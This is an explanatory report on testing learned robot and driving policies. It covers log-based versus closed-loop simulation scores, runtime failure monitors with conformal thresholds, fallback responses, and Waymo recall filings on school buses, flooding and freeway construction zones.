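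Human recordings help only if the network can relate a person's hand to a robot's gripper. In Physical Intelligence's models, human and robot recordings produced very different internal features when there was little or no pretraining on robot data. As the company increased the amount and variety of robot data from other tasks, the features became much more alike, although the human recordings stayed the same. Varied robot data may therefore be necessary before human videos are useful, at least with this method. Figure instead trained Helix 2.5 on human behaviour first and the chores afterwards, and 爱范儿 reports that the model's success rose predictably as Figure added pretraining data.

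Neither result shows how many homes are enough, because neither comes from a test that varied the number of places while keeping the amount of data fixed. To find out, researchers would have to train several policies on the same number of recordings, spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 homes, and test them all in the same unseen homes. Until household robots succeed much more often in unseen homes, they will also depend on corrections collected after delivery and on alarms that stop them before a mistake does damage.

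## Tests of driving policies on recorded logs and in simulation

A driverless car that fails on a public road can kill someone, so engineers first test driving policies on recorded logs and in simulation. The two methods often rank policies differently.

In log-based evaluation, the policy receives one recorded moment at a time and plans a path for the next few seconds. Its score depends on how far the plan is from the path the human driver took. The car never follows the plan, and the next input comes from the recording. In closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the car as the policy directs and computes what the sensors would register from the new position.

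### How a steering bias passes a log test

Suppose a policy drives along a straight lane at 20 metres a second, and its steering always turns the car left by an extra 0.2 degrees (0.0035 radians) per second. That takes well under a degree at the steering wheel. After t seconds, the car is off its path by about

$$\tfrac12\times 20\times 0.0035\times t^2 = 0.035\,t^2\ \text{metres}$$

In a log test with three-second plans, the errors after one, two and three seconds are 3.5, 14 and 31 centimetres, or 16 on average. This is an excellent score, since learned planners often average about 60 centimetres. The test puts the car back in the middle of the lane for the next recorded moment.

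In simulation, nothing puts the car back when it drifts. Unless the policy has learned to correct the drift, a car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane crosses the lane line after just under five seconds.

A second policy might make steering errors that are twice as large but switch between left and right at every decision, ten times a second. It is the worse driver by the average size of its steering errors on the log. In simulation, the errors nearly cancel, and the car is less than 4 centimetres off course after five seconds.

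### How well log scores predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) first measured the mismatch on a large scale in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and compared each network's squared steering error on recordings with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the half of the networks with the lowest errors, the correlation had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Two networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

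The log test was more informative when the recordings included disturbed driving, which raised the correlation to 0.54. Adding cameras that faced left and right raised it to as much as 0.77, because these views resemble what a car sees after it has strayed. Adding up errors over several steps did not improve the prediction, although it should expose a steady bias. The network that always crashed typically turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake at a junction barely changes the average error, so a log test can miss it, just as it can miss a small bias.

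Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two kinds of score can even run in opposite directions. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which scores planners from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Log-based score | Simulation, replayed traffic | Simulation, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
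| IDM, a fixed formula for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open, a small network that ignores other cars | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which tries 15 variants of IDM and picks one | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, PDM-Closed with learned later waypoints | 84 | 93 | 92 |

A planner's score on recorded logs may have little to do with how well it drives. The learned part of PDM-Hybrid changes only what comes after the first two seconds of a plan, and the simulated car's controller doesn't use that part. The learned part therefore doubled the log-based score without affecting how the car drove. The scoring also causes some of the mismatch. A planner that safely chooses a different lane from the human driver loses points on the log. In simulation, PDM-Closed chooses its manoeuvres with a formula much like the one nuPlan uses to score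 them.

Newer log tests check whether a plan is safe as well as whether it matches the driver's. NAVSIM, for example, simulates a single four-second plan and scores collisions, departures from the road and progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published log scores with results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. Path error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven systems, where a perfect predictor would reach −1. NAVSIM's score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in simulation, where its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. Eight systems are too few to estimate the strength of the relationship precisely, and a four-second test can't show whether a car recovers from drift that builds up over a minute.

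### Closed-loop benchmarks in 2026

The best systems in that comparison completed about 70% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, while UniAD, an older planner, managed 16%. However, developers usually train on the same kinds of situation that CARLA benchmarks test. To find out how much this matters, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The table gives success rates for the four strongest learned models and for a rule-based driver that the researchers had extended to handle the new situations:

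| Model | What it receives | Familiar route | Changed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | Exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The changes cut the success rates of seven learned models by an average of 22.8% of their original values. PlanT 2.0 received object positions directly from the simulator, so poor perception can't explain its losses. It did especially badly when vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road and the right response was to stop and wait. In one such scene, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to drive at full speed. All four models in the table failed when a wall, usually with a picture of a road on it, blocked the road.

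Closed-loop scores can also mislead. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that if a gap is too narrow to pass, a measure based on reaching the goal gives the same score to a car that correctly stops as to one that fails.

### From ChauffeurNet to training in simulation

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy by plain behaviour cloning on about 60 days of continuous human driving, and it still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. Their network received a drawing of the scene from above, showing the road, traffic lights and other vehicles. They moved the midpoint of recorded paths by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees there, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original route. A computer can redraw the overhead view exactly from the shifted position, which is much harder with camera images.

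Some of these altered paths hit other cars or left the road, which no recorded driver had done. Bansal and colleagues added penalties for both, so that the policy could learn from the bad examples without copying them. They also gave the altered paths a tenth of the weight of real ones and left out the imitation loss for a random half of all training examples.

Bansal and colleagues then started the car off-centre before a bend, in 20 variations. The plain clone never recovered. A clone trained with altered paths alone recovered in half of the cases, and the final policy recovered in all of them. The final policy hit a parked car in 10% of trials, while the other versions hit it in about half. But the plain clone had a lower error than the final policy on ordinary recordings, so anyone choosing between them by that error would have picked the wrong one. The final policy later drove a real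 car, although they did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

Closed-loop training replaces these invented deviations with the policy's own drift, as dataset aggregation does. AlpaSim, a current simulator, reconstructs recorded streets and, as *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains, redraws the camera images at every step from the car's new position. Training on rollouts in AlpaSim made Lao Siji leave the road or its route less often. Collecting the rollouts and training on them took Gao and colleagues only about 36 GPU-hours. However, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that neither closed-loop training nor altered data eliminated the gap between learned and rule-based planners on nuPlan.

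### New cities and left-hand traffic

A test on recorded logs can't distinguish failures caused by drift from those caused by a change of city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving under Distribution Shifts* (2026) trained a planner on recordings from Boston alone. Its average path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Adapting the network during the test removed between 10% and 36% of the increase. These figures don't measure how often the car would have crashed.

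*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) tested the same transfer in closed-loop simulation. A policy cloned from Boston drivers reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios, each nine seconds long. A policy cloned from the same number of Singapore scenarios reached it in only 55%. The change of city therefore accounts for about 13 points, and most of the failures would probably have happened without it. The researchers attribute the failures to the small dataset, which makes a cloned policy prone to compounding errors.

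NOMAD lets the Boston policy practise on a map of Singapore with local speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of local drivers. Copies of the policy control all the cars. Each copy earns a reward for reaching its goal and loses points for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty keeps its driving close to that of the original clone. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, and the share of runs in which a car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%. The same practice on Boston maps helped much less in Singapore.

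The policy cloned from Singapore drivers kept left in Boston, and in one run it met another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a policy that seems to have avoided this habit after learning entirely by practising against copies of itself on maps of US cities. In Singapore, its driving scored 0.747 for realism, against 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. It had apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes on its map, which works on either side of the road. The experiment doesn't show whether the absence of human demonstrations or the variety of maps made the difference.

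### Seeing a sign and knowing the rule

To obey a road sign, a policy has to detect it, know what it requires, work out which lane it governs and carry out the manoeuvre. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) supplies the signs as data, so it does not test detection. It tests planners on rules for 34 signs and counts a run as successful only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Standard planners, which had no explicit access to the rules, reached the destination in more than half of runs but succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0%.

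After further training on examples of lawful driving, PlanT 2.0's success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. On a smaller set of scenes, hiding each sign's type but leaving its plate in place cut success from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the policy was using the signs. In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination. This happened in 24.7% of runs, while it broke the rule in only 3.4%. The test used new streets but the same signs with the same meanings, so it doesn't measure how the policy would respond to an amended law.

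*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) mainly tests whether models that process images and text know local driving rules. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions cover scenes from six countries, without naming the country. Turning right at a red light, for instance, is usually legal in the United States but not in Japan. The largest share of errors came from not knowing the local rule, rather than from misreading the image. Giving the models the right rule recovered much of the lost accuracy, but giving them the wrong one, or placing the right one in a long document covering several countries, lowered accuracy sharply.

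A car could look up local traffic rules as it drives. In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a language model search the local driver's handbook and use it to revise the plan, though the system was too slow to control a car. It reduced the average path error of a planner trained in Singapore and tested on Boston recordings only from 0.63 to 0.62 metres. This test could easily miss a real benefit, because few recorded moments are likely to depend on a rule that differs between the two cities.

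In *DriveMCP*, Nadiri, Cina and Rad (2026) tested a driver-assistance system in CARLA that looks up German or British traffic law. It committed fewer infractions than three simpler versions. One of those also retrieved legal text, so the lookup alone can't explain the whole improvement. Engineers can replace the stored text when a law changes, without retraining the network. Finding the right passage is harder, because a search may match superficial keywords and the legality of one left turn can depend on several provisions (*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

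### Simulated road users

The main weakness of closed-loop simulation is the behaviour of other road users. In the simplest simulators, including the AlpaSim set-up used for Lao Siji, they repeat their recorded movements. If the policy brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may drive into it. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work in which the vast majority of failures in such simulations arose because the other vehicles could not react.

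Simulated cars that react to other traffic usually follow a simple formula. In nuPlan they use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and *Towards learning-based planning* warns that this may favour IDM when it is also the planner under test. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human drivers' recorded paths, these scored 94 among replayed traffic and 80 among reacting traffic. The 14-point drop shows that the simulated traffic departs from the real traffic enough to make competent human driving score much lower, but it doesn't measure how unrealistic the simulated cars are, because a replayed driver can't respond to them.

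In NOMAD's main tests, the policy under test controls every moving car, so it encounters only cars that drive as it does. Real drivers edge forward at junctions, wave others through and misjudge gaps. A policy that has learned to rely on predictable neighbours may handle them badly, and its success rate in simulation would not reflect this. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads. Checking whether they do would require running one policy on the same streets in simulation and in reality, and comparing how often other drivers have to brake for it.

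## Tests of detectors that warn of failure at run time

Tests before deployment can't cover every home or road, so engineers may also use a runtime monitor, a program that tracks the policy while it works and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. The monitor usually condenses the latest observations or actions into a score and triggers the alarm when the score passes a threshold. It is useful only if its alarms come early enough for someone to act on them and seldom interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

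### Unfamiliar, unsure or failing

Some monitors check whether the input looks unfamiliar, some check whether the policy is unsure of its next actions or keeps changing them, and others check whether the task is going wrong. These checks can give different results. A newly painted wall is unfamiliar, but it does no harm if the policy ignores walls. A policy can also fail in a familiar scene. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated stacking task in which the policy failed in 40% of runs even with the usual blocks and target. A policy can be consistent but still wrong, like the robot arm in *LIBERO-PRO* that reached for a bottle that wasn't there.

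Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, found that unfamiliar conditions can cause many false alarms. In his simulation, two mobile robots had to close a box whose size lay outside the range of the demonstrations. The robots still succeeded in 41% of runs, but three monitors that compared image features with those from earlier successes raised a false alarm in every successful run. The same monitors had flagged at most 5% of successes with boxes of familiar sizes. A monitor that checked the consistency of the policy's actions flagged only 7% of the successes with unfamiliar boxes and caught 99% of the failures.

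### Distance in a feature space

Monitors often compare images using the output of the policy's own image encoder, which condenses each image into a few hundred numbers, called features, that matter for choosing actions. Comparing raw pixels would make every shadow look new. A simple monitor stores the features from successful runs and measures how far the current features are from the nearest stored group.

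Römer and colleagues use a less direct distance, called random network distillation:

1. Create a network with random weights and leave it untrained. It turns any set of features into an arbitrary list of numbers.
2. Train another network to reproduce those numbers on features from 10 to 50 successful runs.
3. During a new run, give both networks the current features and measure the distance between their outputs. It tends to be small for familiar features and large for unfamiliar ones, for which the trained network never learned the right output.
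4. Add up the distances over a window of recent steps.

The monitors use a window of several steps because policies often cope with a brief disturbance. When Römer and colleagues used only the current step, the monitors they compared flagged most of the successful runs.

### Disagreement among sampled action chunks

A diffusion policy's action chunks can vary widely even when the policy isn't uncertain, for example when there are two good ways around a cup. Römer and colleagues therefore measure how scattered the chunks are rather than how far apart they are.

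Their monitor samples between 30 and 256 chunks for the same observation. For each future step, it divides space into cells and counts how many of the predicted gripper positions fall into each one. If $p_c$ is the share in cell $c$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

If 16 of 32 samples fall into one cell left of the cup and the other 16 into one cell right of it, the entropy is 1 bit, however wide the cup. If the samples spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits. The monitor sums the entropy over all steps in the chunk and then over a window of recent decisions. It raises an alarm only when this total and the unfamiliarity score are both too high.

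Agia's consistency check compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks. If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes eight, the second half of one chunk covers the same moments as the first half of the next. At each decision, the monitor samples many chunks, measures the statistical distance between the old and new predictions for those moments, and adds it to a running total, which grows large if the robot keeps switching back and forth between two plans.

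The check can also raise a false alarm when the robot chooses one of several valid strategies. For example, as the robot commits to passing the cup on the left, the samples that pass on the right disappear, and the distance jumps. In three tasks with several valid strategies, Römer and colleagues found that the consistency check caught fewer than half of the failures. On recordings of a T-shaped block, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 71%. Agia had reported over 90% on the same task.

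Part of that gap probably comes from how each group adds up the scores. Agia and colleagues sum over the whole run, while Römer and colleagues sum over recent steps. Failed runs usually last until time runs out, so their whole-run totals tend to be higher even if each step looks ordinary. Summing over the whole run can therefore improve accuracy, but the alarm comes late.

### Checking progress and consequences

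A vision-language model can check directly whether a robot is making progress on its task. Agia gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a description of the task, the time limit and a video of the run so far, and asked it to reason about the robot's progress before deciding whether the run was failing. In the box task, it caught 77% of failures and correctly passed 91% of successes. Given only a single image, it classified every run as a failure.

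GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled, but not for one about to knock something over. Agia's full monitor, Sentinel, therefore runs the faster consistency check alongside GPT-4o and raises an alarm if either does. In tests where robots mostly stalled or drifted off, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures, while Sentinel caught 93% with 7% more false alarms.

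A world model offers a faster check because it learns how the scene should respond to the robot's actions. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained one on successful demonstrations. It learns the range of images that normally follow four recent images and the next four commanded actions. It can turn random noise into a compressed version of a plausible next image, much as a diffusion policy turns noise into actions.

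The monitor runs this process backwards, computing the noise that would have produced the image that actually followed. If that noise lies far from the centre of the usual noise distribution, the result was abnormal. For example, if a gripper closes and lifts but the needle stays on the table, each image may look ordinary, and only the sequence shows that the grasp failed. But the check covers only eight frames at a time, so it could miss a step performed correctly at the wrong point in an operation.

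### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Engineers often have few recordings of failures because causing failures on purpose can damage the robot. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only successful runs. For example, after 99 successful runs, engineers take the highest score from each run, sort these 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

Now take a new successful run under the same conditions. Its peak is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 peaks. It passes the threshold only if it holds one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm at any point in the run is at most 5%. In general, with $N$ successful runs and a permitted false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest peak, where

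$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs per task and a rate of 5%, which gives $k=19$, so their threshold was simply the largest peak. With fewer than 19 runs, this method can't guarantee a rate of 5% at all.

The 5% is an average over the sets of runs that engineers might collect. If 19 independent runs all have unusually low peaks, the threshold will be too low. The chance that more than 10% of later successful runs exceed it is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. With 99 runs, the chance is about 2.5%.

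The calculation works for any score, even a random one, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches failures. It also applies to only one monitor at a time. If two monitors each have a 5% false alarm rate and either can stop a run, together they may stop up to 10% of successful runs.

### When new runs no longer resemble the old ones

The ranking argument requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that its peak is no more likely to be high or low than theirs. An environment shift can violate this condition even if it causes no failures. Suppose the peaks in successful runs are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so that a threshold of 13.3 gives 5% false alarms. If the robot moves to a house with red walls and every peak rises by 3, about 44% of successful runs will trigger the alarm. A shift that lowers the scores would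 instead make the detector miss real failures.

Römer and colleagues also saw more false alarms than permitted in their tests, most of which used changed objects or layouts. Averaged over permitted false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, one threshold with the conformal guarantee flagged 13% of successes and caught 59% of failures, while another flagged 16% and caught 72%. They suspect that the excess came from both the shift and the small number of calibration runs, which they had also used to train the monitor. For their main results, they used a lower threshold that lacks the guarantee. It caught more failures but flagged far more successes.

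One response is to calibrate on deliberately altered scenes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) started from SAFE, a monitor that uses a small network trained to predict failure from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. They added distracting objects, reworded the instructions and reran the policy, because it might act differently in the altered scenes. They then trained the small network on these runs, both successful and failed, and included altered runs in the calibration too.

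The monitors were scored with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for the π0 model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for a variant called π0-FAST. But because most runs failed, an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 for π0, higher than the improved monitor, and 0.77 for π0-FAST. These figures are averages over permitted false alarm rates from 10% to 90%, many of them too high for practical use, and they don't show how early the alarms came.

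Adding changes of lighting, table texture and grammar to the distracting objects and simple paraphrases generally made results worse. Rajaprakash and colleagues also point out that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee, since a new home can differ from every altered scene in the calibration set.

### Detection rates, false alarms and warning times

The other monitors have more complete results:

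| Monitor | Test | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | Five tasks, two of them on real robots | 92% | 35% | After 30% of the maximum run length |
| Agia's Sentinel | Real robot pushing a chair, 20 runs | 100% | 10% | 9.6 seconds into the run |
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | Four surgical tasks, two of them on a real robot | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 seconds after the failure began |

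A false alarm rate of 35% is a serious problem for a policy that usually succeeds. If 10 in 100 runs fail, the rates in the table imply about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones. The false alarm rate ranged from 7% with the chair to 56% with the T-shaped block. Requiring both scores to be high was still much better than raising an alarm when either was high. With the same kind of threshold, the either-score rule caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

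The surgical monitor looks far better, but its test for false alarms was easier. All 80 successful runs took place under the same conditions as the calibration runs, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would react to harmless changes, such as tissue of a different colour. Only two of the 80 triggered an alarm, and with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

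The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose, for instance by opening the gripper or covering the image with simulated blood. The monitor detected 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally. With a fixed camera instead of the wrist camera, it detected only 46.2% of all failures, probably because the fixed camera shows the instrument tip less clearly. The tests used synthetic tissue, and one operator supplied all the demonstrations.

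The times in the table don't measure how long someone has to prevent damage. The surgical monitor responds about a second after something has gone wrong, with delays ranging from 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens to 3.4 seconds for an unusual starting position. Agia describes his monitor as detecting failures while they happen. Römer and colleagues aim to predict failures, but they time the alarm from the start of the run rather than from the last moment when the robot could still have recovered.

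### What an alarm is worth

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used simulation to measure the last moment at which a run can still be recovered. They saved the full state of the simulator and the policy at regular points in 1,562 runs on Libero tasks. They then restarted the run several times from each of thousands of these points, trying different responses. They counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

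For OpenVLA-OFT under changed conditions, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a saved point from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it simply carried on. The number rose to 34 when a fixed script could also intervene. The script makes the arm pause, put down anything it is holding and draw back before the policy resumes. It is a very simple fallback controller that uses neither the camera nor the learned policy. In the other 32 failures, neither response gave an even chance at any saved point, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have been enough. Under other conditions, the script lowered the chance of success, so engineers can't assume that a cautious manoeuvre is harmless.

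Stopping the run and resetting the scene is a more general response, but it makes false alarms expensive. Suppose a successful run takes 20 seconds, a failed one times out after 40, a reset takes two minutes, and one run in ten fails. Stopping a doomed run at the start saves 40 seconds, because someone has to reset the scene in either case. This is an average saving of 4 seconds per run. Stopping a good run at the start costs a reset and another attempt. An attempt takes 38 seconds on average, including any retries and resets, so the net loss is $120+38-20=138$ seconds. If $f$ is the share of good runs that the monitor stops, the loss equals the saving when

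$$0.9\times f\times 138 = 4$$

which gives $f$ = 3.2%. Above that rate, even a monitor that spots every failure immediately wastes more time than it saves.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that, with the costs and failure rates in their tests, the break-even false-alarm rate was between 2.0% and 3.3%. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for a while. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, completed tasks cost more than they did with no monitor. Ordinary measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 cost comparisons showed a benefit over never intervening.

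This calculation counts only time and resets. Preventing a failure that could break a glass or injure someone may be worth many unnecessary stops, so a monitor with a 35% false alarm rate could be reasonable for a robot working beside people, though not for one sorting parcels.

### Retrying and calling a person

Retrying avoids a full reset. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) describes a system that halts the robot after a high-confidence failure signal and has another model diagnose the cause. Depending on the diagnosis, the robot repeats the movement, computes a new path or makes a new plan from a fresh look at the scene. These responses take increasing amounts of computation, and the system tries to choose the least demanding one that will fix the problem.

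A retry works best when the mistake is local and recent. *RESETTLE* (2026) reports cases in which a robot dropped an object and picked it up again. In another case, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, but the recovery began only after the arm had moved on, and the robot never dealt with the bowl. A robot in a changed starting pose approached a wine bottle instead of opening a drawer, and the recovery did not return it to the instructed task. In other runs, the monitor never triggered. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

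A person can help when the robot has no suitable response. In *Recova* (2026), a vision-language model monitors the robot and invokes a learned recovery skill if one fits the problem. If none does, a person can demonstrate how to restore the scene, and the system saves the recording. ThriftyDAgger requests human help when several policies disagree or when a learned estimate of failure risk is high.

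Human help also takes time, because the person has to notice the alarm, understand the scene and take the controls. The comparison in *RESCUE* doesn't include human help, and Huang and colleagues leave recovery to future work. We can therefore infer little from a one-second detection delay about whether a surgeon could take over in time. Repeated false alarms make the problem worse if people start to ignore them.

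Other systems limit how long a robot may keep trying. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a drone planner that can retry only within a fixed budget after one of its tools fails. Many systems in the survey check for failure only after an action has finished, so they can retry a missed grasp but can't prevent a collision during the movement.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm at rest above an empty table, but in other situations it can cause an accident. Gao and colleagues warn in the *Physical AI* survey that cutting the power may release a load or make a robot unstable. A humanoid that balances by constantly moving its legs can fall if its motors switch off. A car that stops in a traffic lane can endanger the people behind it, and the basic guarantee in *Learning When to Stop* doesn't cover that danger.

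Gao and colleagues recommend a fallback ladder, an ordered list of responses that don't depend on whatever has failed. Suppose a robot is carrying a pot of hot water when its monitor raises an alarm. If the cameras still work, it can put the pot down on the nearest clear surface. If they don't, it may have to stand still, keep its grip and call for help. Cutting the power would be the worst choice if the gripper needs power to hold on. For each robot and load, engineers therefore have to check in advance which sensors and motors each response needs and whether the robot can hold the load while it waits.

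## Recalls and incidents of driverless cars

Driverless taxis on public roads encounter floods, roadworks and police officers outside planned tests. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in several American cities, and its recall filings describe some of their failures in detail. The filings seldom include enough information about the software to show whether a failure came from distribution shift or an ordinary design error.

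### What a recall filing contains

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report describes the defect, the risk and the remedy, and gives the number of vehicles affected and a chronology. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means it sends them new software or restricts where they may drive.

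Waymo left the field for the cause blank in its recall filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. It sometimes gave part of the cause in the description of the defect, but none of these filings covers how Waymo trained the software or what the training data contained. Deployed driving systems combine learned networks with hand-written rules, maps and help from remote staff. A car may therefore drive incorrectly because a network incorrectly interprets an unfamiliar scene, because an engineer wrote a bad rule, or because two sound components work badly together.

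Each of the three filings estimates that 100% of the vehicles have the defect. This figure counts every car that ran the affected software, whether or not it malfunctioned.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers have to wait until it finishes. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a media report about one of its cars. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed near children getting off a bus, and turned left around the front of the bus.

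Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on too early. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off while the stop arm was still out.

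Engineers changed one component, and another responded badly to its new output. There is no sign in the filing that the buses, the streets or the law had changed. If the second component had learned from the old predictions, one could call the new output a shift in its inputs. But it is unclear from the filing whether that component was learned, and a hand-written rule could have failed the same way.

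Waymo's engineers noticed in October that cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November they installed an update that prioritizes staying still for the bus over getting out of the way. Waymo counted 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company's chief safety officer responded to the criticism by saying that, overall, Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

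Waymo tested its software with school buses in Austin, Texas, in December, but *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district had counted 24 violations by January, some of them after the update.

One of these incidents had a different cause from the fault in the recall. On 12 January 2026, a car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives this account and adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Calling a person is a common fallback, but in this case the person's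 answer led a car that had correctly stopped to commit a violation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo replied it had received no citations since March.

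A majority of incidents after the update shows that the problem persisted, but the update may still have helped. The first known incident in the recall filing came eight weeks before Waymo finished the update, and the query opened about 50 weeks after it. At a constant weekly rate over those roughly 58 weeks, about 86% of incidents would have come after the update. If only 60% did, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. School holidays and changes in fleet size complicate this comparison, and the total number of incidents isn't public. The most useful figure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, but the recall filing doesn't include those counts.

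### Dark signals and a flooded road

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions. Waymo said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. Because so many signals were dark at once, these requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give the software information about power cuts so that cars could proceed more decisively.

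A test with one car at one dark signal would probably not have revealed this problem, because the delay came from many cars needing help at once. Waymo filed no recall over it, so anyone relying only on recall filings would miss the event.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after a single incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty taxi reached deep water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping. Better detection alone would not have prevented this, because the car responded wrongly to what it had detected.

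That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This was an interim remedy while the company worked on a permanent one. It makes a car less likely to encounter deep water but does not improve how the car responds to it, so a later period without incidents would be little evidence of how well the software handles flooded roads.

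### Closed freeway lanes

In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. The company responded with software and operational changes, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones | Freeway restrictions until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
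| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | New freeway restrictions, then a recall and a software update in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Freeway ban in California from 11 November |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes | Freeway halt in all markets and another recall |

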